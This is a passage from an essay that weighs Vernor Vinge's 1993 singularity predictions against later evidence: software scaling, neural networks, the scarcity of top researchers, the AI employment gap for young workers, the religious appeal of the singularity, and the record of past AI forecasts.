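| 1 thousand | 3 | |
| 1 million | 6 | 100% |
| 1 billion | 9 | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 33% |

If hardware doubles every 18 months, each row takes 15 years. After 45 years the hardware is a billion times better and the software four times better. The percentages depend on what counts as one unit of hardware, which the rule doesn't specify. But whatever the unit, every thousandfold gain in hardware adds the same amount to software, so exponential progress in hardware produces linear progress in software.

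Vinge did not claim that Murphy's Counterpoint was true. He called it "a bungle", since he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. How well the rule fits AI depends on the measure. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that training a language model with a thousand times as much computing power lowered its error in predicting text by only about 30%, which seems to fit the rule. The rule fits much less well if effectiveness means usefulness, because a modest fall in this error can separate a model that writes nonsense from one that writes working programs.

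Vinge had also written in 1993 that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvements. Only clock speeds levelled off at about that time, because of heat.

He also expected the 2050 analyst to look back on a series of software disasters, starting with the Y2K problem, the fear that programs which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Few did, because of careful repairs. Large failures still happen, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But Vinge saw that some of these disasters would happen even on the way to a singularity, so they are poor evidence against one. He suggested watching instead how people build very large systems.

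### Software that resembles an animal

If programmers kept engineering large systems by specifying every step, Vinge would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought a singularity was probably coming. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. He thought the biological approach would be more reliable for extremely large systems, so people would accept some animal unpredictability even where lives were at stake, as they always had with dogs.

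This sign has appeared roughly on time. Fourteen years after Vinge wrote, a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the leading AI systems have been neural networks ever since. Developers train them on examples instead of writing their rules, and the same question can produce different answers. Researchers have to study the finished network much as biologists study an organism, and Anthropic called one such study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Neural networks also help steer driverless taxis, so people do trust them with their lives.

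Traditional engineering is still in use. Neural networks run on ordinary software, and the programs that AI systems write are usually the deterministic kind that Vinge thought would reach its limits. The sign still counts against his second scenario, because developers found a way to get complex behaviour without specifying it. It is weaker evidence for his first scenario, since a method that overcomes one obstacle may fail at the next.

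### Scarce experts

A shortage of people with rare skills ordinarily limits growth, even in good research groups. Vinge wrote that another symptom of an approaching singularity would be an end to the "crippling shortages" of scientists, engineers and business people in the most effective groups. Machines would presumably fill the gaps.

In the summer of 2025 the leading AI companies still depended heavily on their best researchers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. No company would pay that for work a machine could do. AI has since taken over more of the research at these companies, but that could worsen the shortage of top researchers for a while, because a researcher's rare good ideas are worth more when she directs a thousand capable programs than when she directs three assistants. Demand for such people might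 therefore not fall until shortly before the singularity, which would make falling demand a poor warning sign.

### Work for the young

Vinge's third symptom was "true, persistent technological unemployment", rather than jobs moving from one industry to another. In 1993 he expected automation to take higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity".

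The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used the American payroll company ADP's records of millions of workers up to June 2026. The paper found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

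Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the two changes behind the 19% figure in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. A group that goes from 100 to 89 ends up 19% below one that goes from 100 to 110, so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Some young people who would once have become programmers may have found other work, which Vinge explicitly excluded from his definition.

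Other details do suggest that AI plays a part. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more for assistance. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge from practice. One would expect this pattern, because language models learn from text. It also partly fits Vinge's picture of productive work becoming confined to an elite, although so far that elite is mainly older people.

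Critics proposed other causes for the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show smaller gaps than ADP's records do. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

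Studies of other data disagree with each other. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so it may not explain the earliest effects. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and found essentially no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours by 2024. Their data end well before the Stanford data, and Danish employers may differ from American ones. But the lasting, general unemployment that Vinge described had not arrived by the middle of 2026.

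### Techno-transcendentalism

People who want a singularity will easily see signs of one. Several of the 1998 commenters suspected that the idea appealed to people because of religious hope, and some of these commenters shared that hope.

Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition of seeking a higher state of existence. People had tried prayer, moral behaviour and mental discipline, and "techno-transcendentalism" added a fourth way, through knowledge and skill. He counted among its followers Marxists, Freudians, believers in eugenics, people who had promised nuclear power too cheap to meter and people who expected encryption to set everyone free. He noticed that such dreams often came with contempt for ordinary society, which is "often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds".

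Yet Brin thought a singularity highly likely. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity needed a rapid growth in wisdom to survive, and that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". This is a good reason to hope for a wiser society but not evidence that one is coming, so Brin was engaging in the wishful thinking he warned about.

Max More found in the singularity "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", meaning the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect age begin. He concluded only that such an attractive idea deserved critical examination, and then attacked its assumptions about speed without mentioning religion again.

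Enthusiasts often made statements that supported the comparison. Yudkowsky called the final stage of the singularity the "Techno-Rapture". When he announced his web essay in 1996, he said that it included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's plan to bring back his dead father and reports that he assured an audience that some of them would live for five hundred years. If he dies before 2029, he wants future robots to scan his frozen body and revive him, though he admits that dying "would be a setback".

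Vinge admitted to Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and said that any thinker who denied such a bias was deceiving himself. He also warned, about Yudkowsky, that successful ideologies tend to present a change as both good and inevitable. Vinge's own 1993 essay had presented the singularity as inevitable if it was possible at all, because any country that banned an advance in automation would let someone else get it first. But he thought the result might be "pretty bad". He did not consider his warning conclusive, since a change is sometimes both good and inevitable.

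Wanting a prediction to come true doesn't make it less likely, but it is a reason to trust independent evidence over the forecaster. The charge of wishful thinking is therefore serious when a forecast rests on the forecaster's own confidence. In September 1998 Yudkowsky asked himself why he believed the singularity would happen and answered, "Because I, personally, think I can do it." His hopes matter a great deal there, because readers have only his confidence to judge. The charge matters much less for Vinge's argument about bans, which anyone can check against the history of arms races.

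Hope can also bias a forecast toward either early or late dates. Vinge pointed out that people had long speculated about superhuman intelligence a million years in the future, when it makes "a comforting goal", and found it unsettling only when someone moved it into the near future. People who want humans to remain the most intelligent beings on Earth have a motive to prefer late dates.

### What the record of predictions shows

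In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly proposed a version of the charge that can be checked against the dates above. His "Maes-Garreau law" holds that experts tend to expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit. Some of the dates seem to fit. Good was 84 at the end of the twentieth century, Vinge would have been 86 at the end of 2030, and Kurzweil would be 81 in 2029. Yudkowsky's date does not fit, because he was only 26 at the end of 2005.

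Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law on a much larger collection, 95 predictions in all, and found no support for it, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Their paper *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) reported that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, and that expert predictions looked no different from past predictions that had already failed.

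A date twenty years away suits a forecaster because it is near enough to interest people and too far off to embarrass anyone soon. But people might also honestly settle on twenty years, without wishful thinking, if they know that several breakthroughs are still missing and have no idea how long each will take. The latest predictions could still be true even though they resemble failed ones. The resemblance shows that expertise had not yet made anyone noticeably better at predicting dates, and that a date deserves little weight without the reasoning behind it.

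Armstrong and Sotala's later paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), examined five cases, including the forecasts in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Volunteers judged fewer than half of his predictions for 2009 to be even weakly true, whereas Kurzweil's own count was 86%. Many of the predictions were vague enough to allow both verdicts. People could disagree in the same way about his dates of 2029 and 2045 unless they agree beforehand on what would count as human-level AI.

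The choice of definition can move a date by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was whether machines could take over every human occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. In 2023, the 2047 date was 24 years away, as 2029 was when Kurzweil predicted it in 2005. Both fall within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most common.
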